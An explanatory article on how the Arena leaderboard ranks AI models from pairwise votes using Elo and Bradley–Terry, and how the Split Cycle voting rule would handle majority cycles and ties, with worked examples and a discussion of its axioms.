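# Split Cycle and AI model leaderboards: majority cycles and ties in pairwise arena votes

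## How do pairwise votes become a ranking of AI models?

A leaderboard for AI models is a public table that ranks systems such as chatbots from best to worst. Many leaderboards are based on fixed tests with known answers. Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, uses votes instead. A visitor reads two answers from two unnamed AI models and picks the better one. No visitor ranks all the models, so the site needs a rule for turning these two-way comparisons into a single list. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model one score. Voting theory offers other rules, including Split Cycle, which was developed by the voting theorists Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit and uses head-to-head majorities instead of scores.

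### A battle, step by step

Each comparison on Arena is called a battle. A visitor types any prompt, and the site draws two AI models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor then votes for the better answer, or continues the conversation with both models before choosing. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also describes "tie" and "both are bad" buttons for people who cannot choose. The site reveals the names only after the vote, then draws new models for the next prompt. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the official rankings only if the models were still anonymous at the time.

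By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 AI models. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, so there were about 200 votes per pair on average, but Chiang and colleagues concentrated the votes on pairs of similar strength, where the order was hardest to establish.

Arena excludes some votes from the ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters, tightened in July 2025, that thin out very common prompts (about 10% of all votes) and remove conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%). Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and the resulting votes have counted since 12 May. Visitors can skip the vote in these battles, and Arena ignores the skips, so these battles produce no tie votes.

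### Elo ratings

Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May 2023, with nine models and 4,700 votes. They wanted a method that could handle many models without data on every pair and could rank a new model after few comparisons. They also wanted a "unique order", meaning that for any two models, the list should show which ranks higher or whether they are tied. They chose the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players.

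Let a and b be the current ratings of models A and B. The Elo formula for A's chance of winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a chance of one half, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. After the battle, A's rating changes by the gap between the result and the forecast:

new a = a + K × (result − E).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how far one battle can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

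On the first leaderboard, Vicuna-13B led with 1169 points and Koala-13B came second with 1082. The formula gives Vicuna a 62% chance of beating Koala. If K is 32 and Koala wins, Koala gains 32 × 0.62, or about 20 points, which raises it to about 1102 and lowers Vicuna to about 1149. If Vicuna had won, it would have gained only about 12 points, because an expected result changes the ratings less than an upset does.

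The same votes can produce different rankings depending on the order of the battles. If models A and B both start at 1000, K stays at 32, and each beats the other once, the model that wins the second battle finishes ahead, with about 1001.5 to the other's 998.5.

This drawback is acceptable in chess, since players improve and decline and a recent game is better evidence than an old one. A chess federation also has to update ratings as results come in from many places. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023), an update from the research group behind the site, explains why neither reason applies to AI models. The group had the entire history of battles, and most AI models stay the same from one month to the next. It had first tried to steady the Elo ratings by shuffling the battles into 1,000 different orders. That gave stable scores, but the confidence intervals (the ranges of plausible values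 around each score) were too wide. The group then switched to Bradley–Terry, which ignores the order of battles. The two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same rankings, but Bradley–Terry gave steadier scores and better intervals.

The assumption that models stay the same can fail, because a company can change a model behind its public interface without notice. As part of the switch, LMSYS separated the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which it had previously pooled. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. People may really have preferred the March version, but LMSYS also considered two other possible explanations, that the site's users had changed and that the retired March version had never been compared with later models.

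### The Bradley–Terry fit

The method is older than Elo. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to the later formal treatment by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Each AI model has a score s, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))).

This is the Elo curve in different units. Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted win probabilities. Fitting the scores therefore requires a convention, such as setting one model's score to zero. Arena rescales the fitted scores to the familiar range of chess ratings, a step it describes as purely cosmetic.

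Elo adjusts two ratings after each battle, whereas Bradley–Terry uses all the battles together to find the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate. For any list of scores, the formula gives a probability for each recorded outcome, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood. In practice, the software maximises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, which peaks at the same scores.

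If there are only two models and A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, the likelihood is highest when A's predicted chance of winning is 60%. This requires a score difference of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, which is about 70 points on the Elo scale.

Now add a model C that loses to B by the same 60 to 40 and has never been paired with A. The two gaps add up to 0.81, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time. The method can therefore rank models that have never been paired, provided that some chain of battles connects them. The 69% relies on the assumption, since no vote has tested it.

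Now suppose A and C also meet 100 times and split the votes evenly. No list of scores can match all three results of 60%, 60% and 50%. The fitted scores instead make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, which is 110 for A, 100 for B and 90 for C. They predict 53% for A over B, 53% for B over C and 57% for A over C. All three predictions are wrong even though the totals are right, and the ranking A, B, C doesn't show this.

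Chiang and colleagues define the target of the fit as the scores that come closest to the real voting pattern, and they use confidence intervals that remain valid in large samples even where the Bradley–Terry formula is false. These intervals measure the uncertainty about those scores, but not how closely the scores match the voting pattern.

### What Arena runs now

LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announces the open-source package behind the site's vote-based leaderboards. The package fits the Bradley–Terry model and computes the intervals from a formula, whereas the older code estimated them by resampling the votes many times. The Agent Arena leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, instead draws on behavioural signals such as retries and file downloads.

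The current fit departs from the textbook version in two ways, the first of which is reweighting. New and leading models appear in more battles than others, so without a correction the pairs with the most battles would dominate the fit. Each battle is therefore weighted in inverse proportion to how often its pair occurs, and a vote on a pair with 100 battles counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with 1,000. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, states that the scores remain unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. That is fair if the goal is to find the best-fitting scores for an even spread of pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula held exactly, the weights would affect only the precision of the scores. Because it may not hold, the weights also influence which scores the fit produces. A drawback of reweighting is wider intervals, as happened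 when Arena introduced an improved scheme in July 2025.

The other departure is to add terms for things besides the model itself that sway voters. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for an answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists. The length term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so 500 against 520 tokens (pieces of words) counts as only 0.02, while 20 against 40 counts as 0.33. The regression then estimates a coefficient for each feature alongside the models' scores. Length mattered most. With these terms included, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang are cautious about what this proves, because a longer answer may also be a better one and the data cannot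 fully separate length from quality.

In May 2026, Arena used the same method to correct two biases in the battles it draws from ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured a model from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. A plain count of votes doesn't correct for these biases, so they can affect any ranking rule that starts from counts.

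### Margins, majorities and cycles

The win matrix gives, for every pair of AI models, the probability that a voter prefers one to the other. For 50 models, that makes 1,225 separate numbers. Bradley–Terry replaces them with 50 scores, of which 49 are free because a convention fixes one. Having fewer numbers to estimate makes the method workable with few votes. Election rules such as Split Cycle use the matrix more directly, by looking at which model beats which.

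*An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2022) defines the margin of x over y as the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x. A positive margin is a head-to-head victory. On Arena, votes have to stand in for voters. If A gets 60 votes, B gets 30 and 10 are for a tie, the margin of A over B is 30, since tie votes are not counted. Margins differ from win rates, since 600 votes to 400 and 6 votes to 4 both give a 60% win rate but have margins of 200 and 2.

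The margin graph shows each model as a point, with an arrow from x to y wherever x beats y and the margin written beside the arrow. A model that beats every other model is called a Condorcet winner and has an obvious claim to first place. There may be no Condorcet winner, because the arrows can form a loop, called a majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

It is tempting to blame a cycle on confused voters, but perfectly consistent ones can produce it. Pacuit (2012), in *PHIL 308S*, a set of lecture slides on voting theory, uses the standard example of three voters:

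| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer model A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The two-to-one majorities form a cycle even though each voter's own ranking is consistent, because a different pair of voters makes up each majority. One person could produce the same pattern by ranking the models one way for code, another for essays and a third for translation.

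No list of scores can reproduce all three majorities. It would need s(A) above s(B), s(B) above s(C) and s(C) above s(A), which would put s(A) above itself. This applies to any method that predicts each majority from one number per model, including Bradley–Terry. Given these nine votes, Bradley–Terry gives the three models equal scores and predicts an even split in every contest, although the votes in each contest split two to one.

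Majority cycles are the most obvious way for votes to violate the Bradley–Terry model, but votes can also violate it badly without a cycle. Fang and colleagues explain that Bradley–Terry probabilities obey a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A has at least an even chance against B, and B has at least an even chance against C, then A's chance against C must be no lower than the higher of those two chances. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time. The majorities give the order A, B, C, but the Bradley–Terry formula would require A to beat C about 84% of the time.

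Pairwise majorities can also hide the fact that a large minority dislikes all the top-ranked models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them from a down to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In another, preferences are mixed so that every pairwise result is the same, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Bradley–Terry gives both populations the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f. Users who try the top three will find their favourite in the second population, but in the first, 40% of users will see only models they dislike. The paper criticises Bradley–Terry, but Split Cycle could not tell the two populations apart either, because their margin graphs are identical.

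### Four things called a tie

The word "tie" has several meanings in this subject, and they come apart easily.

A tie vote means that one person preferred neither answer in a single battle. LMSYS counted such a vote as half a win and half a loss for each model in its December 2023 Bradley–Terry fit.

Two models have a zero margin when equally many people prefer each one to the other. This can happen without any tie votes, as when 50 people choose A and 50 choose B. The margin can also be nonzero when most votes are ties. If 90 out of 100 people vote for a tie and the other ten choose A, the margin of A over B is ten.

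Two models can also be level because neither defeats the other under Split Cycle. The rule discards the weakest victory or victories in every majority cycle and counts the remaining ones as defeats. In the three-voter example, every margin is one, so the rule discards all three victories and no model defeats another, even though no margin is zero. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) points out that Split Cycle determines strict defeat and does not address indifference, so two candidates may not be equally good even if neither defeats the other.

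Two models are in a statistical tie when the votes don't give enough evidence to tell which one people prefer. If A leads B by 52 votes to 48, A has a head-to-head victory, but a fair coin tossed 100 times would give a gap at least that wide about three times in four. Fitted scores are uncertain in the same way. In the sample output that LMArena published with its package, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1098 points and Grok 4 has 1093, with intervals of 1082 to 1114 and 1078 to 1108. To make such cases visible, Arena now reports a rank spread for each model, from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. More votes can break a statistical tie, but they would not remove a majority cycle that reflects what people really prefer.

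## How does Split Cycle resolve a majority cycle?

In a majority cycle, every AI model loses to another model in the loop, so none can claim first place on the ground that it never lost. Split Cycle breaks the loop at its weakest point and lets the other victories stand. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *Split Cycle*, give the rule in two steps:

1. In each majority cycle, mark the victory with the smallest margin. If several victories share the smallest margin, mark them all.
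2. After checking every cycle, discard the marked victories. The remaining victories count as defeats.

A model wins if no other model defeats it. All marking comes before any discarding, so the order in which the cycles are checked doesn't matter.

### An example with three models

Suppose that three AI models meet in pairs, with 1,000 votes per pair and no tie votes.

| Victory | Votes | Margin | Under Split Cycle |
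|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 600–400 | 200 | Defeat |
| B over C | 550–450 | 100 | Defeat |
| C over A | 520–480 | 40 | Discarded |

The three victories form one cycle, and C's victory over A has the smallest margin, so Split Cycle discards it. A defeats B and B defeats C, so only A is undefeated.

A wins even though more people preferred C to A than A to C. Each model loses to one other, so any single winner would overrule a majority. Choosing A overrules a margin of 40, while choosing B would overrule a margin of 200 and choosing C would overrule a margin of 100.

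Now suppose every victory in the cycle is 550 to 450. All three margins are 100, so the rule discards all three, and A, B and C are all undefeated. If one person then switches from C to A, C's margin over A falls to 98 and A becomes the only winner.

Holliday and Pacuit also describe the rule as a threshold, as in sports where a player must win by two points. A cycle raises the margin needed for a defeat, but only until the cycle breaks. In the table above, counting only victories by more than 40 removes C's victory over A and breaks the cycle. The threshold for these three models is therefore 40, and the victories by 200 and 100 count as defeats because they exceed it.

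### The path test

Listing every cycle is impractical on a large leaderboard. Fifty models make 19,600 groups of three, and there are far more possible loops of greater length. An equivalent test avoids the list. A majority path from y to x is a chain of head-to-head victories that starts at y and ends at x. The test is:

x defeats y if x's margin over y is positive and larger than the weakest link of every majority path from y back to x.

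The two versions agree because a path from y back to x forms a cycle with x's victory over y. That victory stays unmarked only if some link on the path has a smaller margin.

In the example, the only path from B back to A runs through C, with margins of 100 and 40. A's margin of 200 over B is larger than 40, so A defeats B. C does not defeat A, because C's margin of 40 over A is smaller than both margins on the path from A through B to C, which are 200 and 100.

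A version of the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can find the strongest path between every pair of models. It takes one model at a time and checks, for every pair, whether a path through that model is stronger than the strongest found so far. For 50 models this takes about 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000, checks.

A victory can also belong to several cycles. Suppose B beats A by 120, C beats B by 100, D beats C by 80, A beats C by 60, and A and B each beat D by 40. This pattern comes from a four-candidate example in Holliday and Pacuit's paper, but the numbers are new.

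| Cycle | Margins in order | Victory to discard |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, back to B | 120, 60, 100 | A over C |
| B, D, C, back to B | 40, 80, 100 | B over D |
| B, A, D, C, back to B | 120, 40, 80, 100 | A over D |

The remaining defeats are B over A, C over B and D over C, so D is the only winner. D beat one model and lost to two, but each loss had the smallest margin in a cycle. The example also shows that defeat need not be transitive. D defeats C and C defeats B, but D does not defeat B, which beat D head-to-head.

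### Why someone is always undefeated

The defeats that remain cannot form a cycle. Every defeat is also a head-to-head victory, so a cycle of defeats would be a majority cycle. But Split Cycle discards the victory with the smallest margin in every majority cycle, so it would have discarded at least one of those defeats.

Because the defeats contain no cycle, at least one model is undefeated. A path that starts at any model and repeatedly moves to a model that defeats the current one never returns to an earlier model. There are finitely many models, so the path must end, and it can end only at an undefeated model.

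### Local and direct defeats

*On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) places Split Cycle in a family of rules that look only at the members of a cycle when deciding which of its victories to remove. Another member of the family, the top cycle, removes every victory that lies on a cycle. In the first example, it would leave A, B and C all undefeated, whatever the margins. All rules in the family satisfy expansion consistency, meaning that a candidate who wins in each of two line-ups also wins when the two are combined. Split Cycle's use of margins distinguishes it from the other rules in the family.

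Split Cycle treats cycles locally, so a cycle among some models doesn't protect a model outside it from defeat. Suppose A, B and C beat one another in a cycle, each by 100, and all three beat D by 10. D beats nobody, so it lies on no cycle, and all three small victories over D count as defeats. Minimax, which chooses the candidate whose worst loss is smallest, would pick D even though D lost to every other model.

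Split Cycle's defeats are also direct, meaning that x can defeat y only if more voters prefer x to y than y to x. Some related rules, such as Beat Path, allow indirect defeats. Suppose that B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, each by 100 votes. A also beats C by 100 and ties with B and D. Under Split Cycle, A defeats C, while A, B and D are undefeated. But a majority path leads from A through C and D to B, and none leads back to A. The Schwartz criterion, a well-known condition on voting rules, therefore excludes B and D.

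Holliday and Pacuit reject the criterion because they would find it hard to explain to B's supporters why A eliminated B when A did not beat B and neither C nor D defeated B.

### The original case for the rule

Holliday and Pacuit proposed Split Cycle mainly to avoid spoiler effects and no-show paradoxes. A spoiler is a losing candidate whose presence makes another candidate lose. In Florida's presidential vote in 2000, George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes, Al Gore 2,912,253 and Ralph Nader 97,488. Gore would probably have won if Nader had dropped out.

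Ranked ballots don't cure the problem by themselves. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Holliday and Pacuit use a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | Republican | Democrat | Progressive |
| 29 | Democrat | Progressive | Republican |
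| 34 | Progressive | Democrat | Republican |

The Democrat is eliminated first, and the Progressive then beats the Republican. Yet 63 of the 100 voters prefer the Democrat to the Republican, and 66 prefer the Democrat to the Progressive, so the Democrat would have won if the Republican had not run.

To prevent such cases, Holliday and Pacuit propose a condition called stability for winners. If x would win without y in the race, and more voters prefer x to y than y to x, then x must still win when y joins. Split Cycle satisfies this condition. Candidate y cannot defeat x because it lost to x head-to-head. Adding y also cannot cause another candidate to defeat x, because a new candidate can create cycles but cannot remove any, and under Split Cycle a cycle can only cancel victories.

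In a no-show paradox, voters get a worse result by voting than by staying at home. Take an instant-runoff election with nine voters. Two rank the candidates A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; one ranks them C, A, B; and three rank them C, B, A. A is eliminated first, and B then beats C by five votes to four. Adding two voters who rank the candidates A, B, C changes the winner to C, their last choice, because B is now eliminated first and C beats A by seven votes to four.

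Under Split Cycle, new voters who rank a winner first cannot make it lose, and new voters who rank a loser last cannot make it win. Holliday and Pacuit object to rules that allow either outcome because those rules respond in the wrong direction to clear support or rejection. Their objection is not that such rules reward people for staying at home, since every reasonable rule rewards some kind of strategic behaviour.

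Split Cycle does not in general satisfy a stricter condition called participation, under which new voters who prefer x to y must never change the winner from x to y. Holliday and Pacuit do not count this against Split Cycle because they do not accept the condition. The new voters may rank a third candidate above x, and their ballots can then help that candidate defeat x.

Steve Eppley in 2000 and Jobst Heitzig in 2004 had posted similar ideas to a mailing list about election methods. Holliday and Pacuit learned of these posts only after writing their paper. Most of Holliday and Pacuit's proofs about the rule's properties also have computer-checked versions in the proof language Lean.

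### Defeats and winners

Split Cycle can return either the defeat relation, which lists who defeats whom, or only the set of undefeated candidates, who are the winners. A rule that returns a non-empty set of winners is called a social choice correspondence. In the first example, the defeat relation consists of A over B and B over C, so A is the only winner.

The set of undefeated candidates carries less information than the defeat relation. A rule under which A defeats both B and C would return the same set with a different defeat relation. On a leaderboard, the set would identify only the top, while the defeat relation also covers the models below it.

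### The axioms

An axiomatic characterisation is a list of conditions that only one rule satisfies, so anyone who accepts the conditions has to accept the rule. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, proved that among the rules satisfying six axioms, Split Cycle recognises the most defeats. Rules that recognise fewer defeats could also satisfy the six axioms. Ding and colleagues added axioms that exclude these rules and proved uniqueness for both the defeat relation and the set of winners.

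Their theorem for the set of winners uses eight axioms when voters rank all candidates without ties. Five are standard:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | Exchanging ballots between voters does not change the winners |
| Neutrality | Renaming the candidates renames the winners in the same way |
| Upward Homogeneity | A loser still loses if every voter gains an identical twin |
| Monotonicity for two candidates | In a two-candidate race, a winner that moves up on a ballot still wins |
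| Neutral Reversal | Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings does not change the winners |

The version for the defeat relation also needs Availability, which guarantees at least one undefeated candidate. A social choice correspondence has this property by definition.

**Coherent IIA** is a weaker form of Kenneth Arrow's Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives. Under Arrow's condition, whether x defeats y may depend only on how each voter ranks x against y. Holliday and Pacuit argue that this is too strict. Suppose two voters rank three models A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. A beats B by two votes to one, C comes last on every ballot, and A should clearly defeat B. The earlier three-voter cycle (A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B) has the same votes between A and B and differs only in where voters rank C, so Arrow's condition would require A to defeat B there too. By symmetry, B would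 then defeat C and C would defeat A, leaving no winner.

Coherent IIA keeps Arrow's IIA except where cycles interfere. If y loses, there must be some x such that y still loses in every election where every voter ranks x and y in the same order as before and the cycles are no worse. The cycles count as no worse if the new margin graph can be made from the old one by removing candidates other than x and y, or by shrinking or deleting margins other than the one between x and y.

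In the first example, B loses because of A. B must still lose if C drops out, or if C's margin over A shrinks from 40 to 10. If B's margin over C and C's margin over A both grew to 200, the axiom would no longer apply, and Split Cycle would discard all three victories, including A's over B.

**Coherent Defeat** covers pairs that no cycle affects. If x beats y head-to-head and no majority path leads from y back to x, then y must lose. This is why D loses in the example where three models in a cycle all beat it by 10. Ding and colleagues argue that a head-to-head victory is a reason for a defeat and that a majority path back is the only possible counterargument, so the defeat should stand when there is no such path.

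**Tolerant Positive Involvement** requires a winner x to remain a winner when a new voter ranks x above every candidate that x does not beat. In the first example, A beats B but not C, so A must still win if a new voter ranks them B, A, C, even though this voter prefers B. The older axiom of Positive Involvement would protect A only from voters who put A first.

Instant-runoff voting satisfies the older axiom but not the tolerant one. Suppose that four voters rank Y, X, Z, three rank X first, and two rank Z, X, Y. X beats both rivals head-to-head and wins the runoff after Z is eliminated. If one more voter ranks Z, X, Y, then X and Z tie with three first places each. If the rule eliminates everyone who shares the lowest total, both go out and Y wins, even though the new voter prefers X to Y.

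For the defeat relation, Positive Involvement in Defeat replaces the tolerant axiom. It requires that if x does not defeat y, adding a voter who ranks y above x does not cause x to defeat y.

### Why only Split Cycle fits

The first example illustrates both halves of the proof, if one imagines that the votes come from people who each rank all three models.

One half of the proof shows that no rule satisfying the axioms can reject a candidate whom Split Cycle leaves undefeated. Suppose a rule rejects A. By Coherent IIA, one rival must be responsible, and A must lose to that rival even when only those two run. Anonymity, Neutrality and two-candidate Monotonicity together imply that the loser of a two-candidate race has fewer supporters than its opponent. The rival must therefore be C, the only model that beats A.

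If the ballots change so that A's margin over B and B's margin over C both shrink to 40, while every voter keeps the same order of A and C, A still loses by Coherent IIA. The three models now form a cycle in which every margin is 40, and the ballots can be chosen so that the models are symmetric. By Anonymity and Neutrality, B and C must then lose too, which is impossible because some model must win. Upward Homogeneity and Neutral Reversal make it possible to add enough voters for this rearrangement without making A a winner.

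The argument works for any candidate that Split Cycle leaves undefeated. Each victory over such a candidate lies on a cycle whose other margins are at least as large as that victory's margin, so the other margins can all shrink to match it.

The other half shows that a rule satisfying the axioms must reject everyone Split Cycle rejects. Suppose 40 voters with the ranking B, A, C join one by one, starting from the election in which A defeats B. Each new voter lowers both A's margin over B and C's margin over A by one. At the end, A still beats B by 160, but C's margin over A is zero. No majority path then leads from B back to A, so B loses by Coherent Defeat.

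We can remove the 40 voters one at a time. Each ranked B above A, the only model that B does not beat. If B had been a winner without these voters, Tolerant Positive Involvement would have kept B a winner as each was added back. B must therefore have been a loser without them.

With many candidates, it is harder to find ballots that break every path from y back to x before x's margin over y falls to zero. Ding and colleagues use a minimal cut, a set of links whose removal blocks every such path and in which every link is needed. Each new voter ranks the candidates in an order that weakens all the links in the cut at once.

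### Ballots allowing ties

Many voters cannot or will not rank every candidate in strict order. A ballot that allows ties still ranks all the candidates, but some may share a place. If A ties with B, and B ties with C, then A also ties with C. A voter who ties two candidates adds nothing to the margin between them, so a "majority" now means a majority of the voters who prefer one of the two to the other.

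Split Cycle works the same way when voters can tie candidates, but one fact used in the proof no longer holds. When every ballot is a strict ranking, each voter raises or lowers every margin by exactly one, so the margins are all even if the number of voters is even and all odd if it is odd. A voter who ties two candidates leaves the margin between them unchanged, so odd and even margins can occur together. With such ballots, any pattern of margins is possible.

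In the half of the proof that adds voters, the last step relies on all margins having the same parity. The method can lower x's margin over y only to 2. Since x still defeats y, every return path must contain a link with a margin below 2, which must be 1. When all margins are even, no link has a margin of 1, so there is no return path and Coherent Defeat applies.

With tied ballots, the argument can fail. Suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 1, C beats A by 1, and D beats A by 2 but ties B and C. Split Cycle counts A's win over B as a defeat of B, because the path from B through C to A has a strength of only 1. Coherent Defeat doesn't apply yet because of that path. Tolerant Positive Involvement covers a new voter only if they rank B above both A and D. Adding this voter lowers A's margin over B to 1 and gives B a margin of 1 over D, while D still beats A by at least 1. The new cycle from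 A through B and D back to A cancels A's defeat of B, so the argument fails.

The remedy is another axiom, **Downward Homogeneity**, under which a winner still wins if we add an exact copy of every voter. So if B loses in the doubled electorate, where all margins are even, B also loses in the original. After the doubling, A beats B by 4, and it is enough to add two voters, one ranking B, A, C, D and one ranking D, B, A, C. A still beats B by 2, no majority path leads from B back to A, and the earlier argument applies.

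The other half of the proof needs **Neutral Indifference**, under which a voter who ties all the candidates does not affect the result. Ties make the symmetrical ring easier to build. Suppose one voter ranks A first, B second and everyone else tied for third, while another ties everyone else for first and ties A and B for last. Together, the two ballots give A a one-vote margin over B and cancel out on every other pair. The proof uses such pairs of ballots to build each link of the ring. To have enough voters who tie A and B, the proof may have to add some completely tied ballots, possibly an odd number.

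Neutral Reversal does not imply this axiom on its own, because a rule could follow one procedure for odd numbers of voters and another for even numbers. The axiom does follow if the rule also satisfies full Homogeneity, under which doubling the electorate changes nothing. A completely tied ballot is its own reverse, so two of them count as an opposite pair. By Neutral Reversal, adding two such ballots to a doubled electorate has no effect. Adding one tied ballot to the original electorate and then doubling it gives the same set of ballots. Since doubling changes nothing, adding one tied ballot to the original electorate has no effect either.

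Theorem 7.11 in Ding and colleagues' paper shows that, when ballots allow ties, Split Cycle is the only social choice correspondence that satisfies Anonymity, Neutrality, two-candidate Monotonicity, Neutral Reversal, Neutral Indifference, Downward Homogeneity, Coherent IIA, Coherent Defeat and Tolerant Positive Involvement. Full Homogeneity can replace Neutral Indifference and Downward Homogeneity. The theorem also establishes margins as the measure of strength, though this choice doesn't affect the winners when every ballot is a strict ranking.

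### Doubts about the axioms

The uniqueness theorem is only as persuasive as its axioms, and it depends mostly on the less familiar ones. Apart from Split Cycle, Ding and colleagues know of only two standard rules that satisfy Tolerant Positive Involvement: Minimax and Weighted Covering. The older, weaker axiom of Positive Involvement would not be enough for the theorem, because they construct a variant of Split Cycle that satisfies it along with all the other axioms.

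The variant ignores the first link of each return path. Suppose that A beats C by 1, C beats B by 5 and B beats A by 3. Under Split Cycle, B defeats A because its margin of 3 exceeds the weakest link, 1, in the return path from A through C to B. The variant ignores that link, which leaves the path with a strength of 5, so A remains undefeated. If a voter who ranks C above A and A above B then joins, A's margin over C falls to zero and the return path disappears. Adding a voter who prefers A to B has therefore caused B to defeat A. Ding and colleagues find it clear that a rule should not behave this way, and someone who agrees has good reason to accept the stronger axiom.

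Coherent Defeat raises a different problem for a leaderboard. Under this axiom, a one-vote margin is enough for a defeat when there is no cycle. That is natural in an election, where the ballots cover the whole electorate, but Arena's votes are only a sample, so a one-vote lead there is a statistical tie.

The axioms also leave Split Cycle indecisive in some elections. Even if no two margins are equal, a race with n candidates can end with as many as n − 2 undefeated. Holliday and Pacuit accept this as a consequence of stability for winners. They cite a theorem that no rule can treat voters and candidates equally, satisfy stability for winners and also name a single winner whenever all the margins differ. They would use a separate tiebreaker to choose among the remaining candidates.

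Split Cycle also fails Reinforcement, a condition on combining groups of voters. If two separate groups vote on the same candidates and have at least one winner in common, the combined electorate should choose exactly the winners they share. Every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner alone violates this condition in some cases. Holliday and Pacuit illustrate this with a group of six voters and a group of three. The version below keeps their set-up but gives C heavier losses in the group of three:

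| Pair | Group of six | Group of three | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4–2 | 1–2 | 5–4 |
| B against C | 4–2 | 3–0 | 7–2 |
| C against A | 4–2 | 0–3 | 4–5 |

Under Split Cycle, A, B and C all win in the group of six because their cycle is symmetrical. In the group of three, B beats both rivals and is the only winner. B is therefore the only model that wins in both groups, but when the votes are combined, A beats both rivals and wins. Bradley–Terry would rank B first if each pairwise preference counted as a battle, because all three models have the same number of battles and B wins 11 of its battles while A wins 10.

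Holliday and Pacuit reply that a rule applied to all nine ballots should not have to match its results for each group alone. In the group of six, A had a clear majority over B, which didn't count only because of the cycle. C did so badly in the group of three that the combined vote has no cycle, so A's majority over B now counts.

They accept that the case for Reinforcement is different if there is a true ranking and each ballot is an independent, imperfect estimate of it. Any voting rule that picks the most likely truth in that setting satisfies Reinforcement. Their reply is therefore more convincing when voters want different things from an AI model than when voters are all judging the same fact, such as whether a piece of code works.

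## Can arena votes be treated as election ballots?

Split Cycle needs only a margin graph, which can be built from arena votes by subtracting, for each pair of models, the votes for one from the votes for the other. But the theorem that singles out Split Cycle assumes that each voter ranks all the candidates, whereas an arena visitor compares two models on one prompt. How strongly the case for Split Cycle applies to a leaderboard therefore depends on how well these votes can stand in for ballots.

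### Turning a vote into ballots

Even though ballots may contain ties, a vote for a over b cannot be treated as a ballot that ranks a above b and ties every other model with both when there are three or more models. If a third model c is tied with both a and b, then a and b must also be tied with each other, which contradicts the vote.

Putting c elsewhere on the ballot doesn't help. Ranking c below a and b adds a vote for a over c and one for b over c, and tying c with b still adds a vote for a over c. Any single ballot that ranks a above b changes at least one other margin for every additional model on the list.

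Two ballots together can replace a vote for *a* over *b*, as in the proof by Ding and colleagues. The first ballot ranks *a* first, *b* second and all the other models tied for third. The second ranks the other models tied for first, with *a* and *b* tied for last.

With four models, the two ballots add up as follows:

| Pair | First ballot | Second ballot | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | +1 | 0 | 1 |
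| a against c or d | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| b against c or d | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| c against d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repeating this for every vote gives an electorate with the same margin graph as the arena. For example, 200 votes for a over b and 150 for b over a become 700 ballots, with a margin of 50 for a. The theorem for ballots allowing ties therefore covers every arena margin graph. Any rule that satisfies the theorem's axioms must pick the same winners as Split Cycle from these stand-in ballots.

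### Opinions that nobody gave

Nobody cast the stand-in ballots, however. On a leaderboard with 400 models, one vote for a over b becomes two ballots, one ranking both models above the other 398 and one ranking both below them. These added rankings cancel out in the margins, but the visitor expressed neither opinion and may never have used most of those 398 models.

The axioms are appealing because we imagine real voters. Tolerant Positive Involvement concerns a new voter who ranks a winner above every candidate that the winner does not beat. Arena visitors never submit such a ranking, since they vote on only one pair. The natural counterpart for an arena is that an extra vote for b over a should never make b lose. Split Cycle meets this condition because the vote can only weaken a's victory over b or strengthen the paths that protect b. Many simpler rules also meet it, including a plain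 count of wins.

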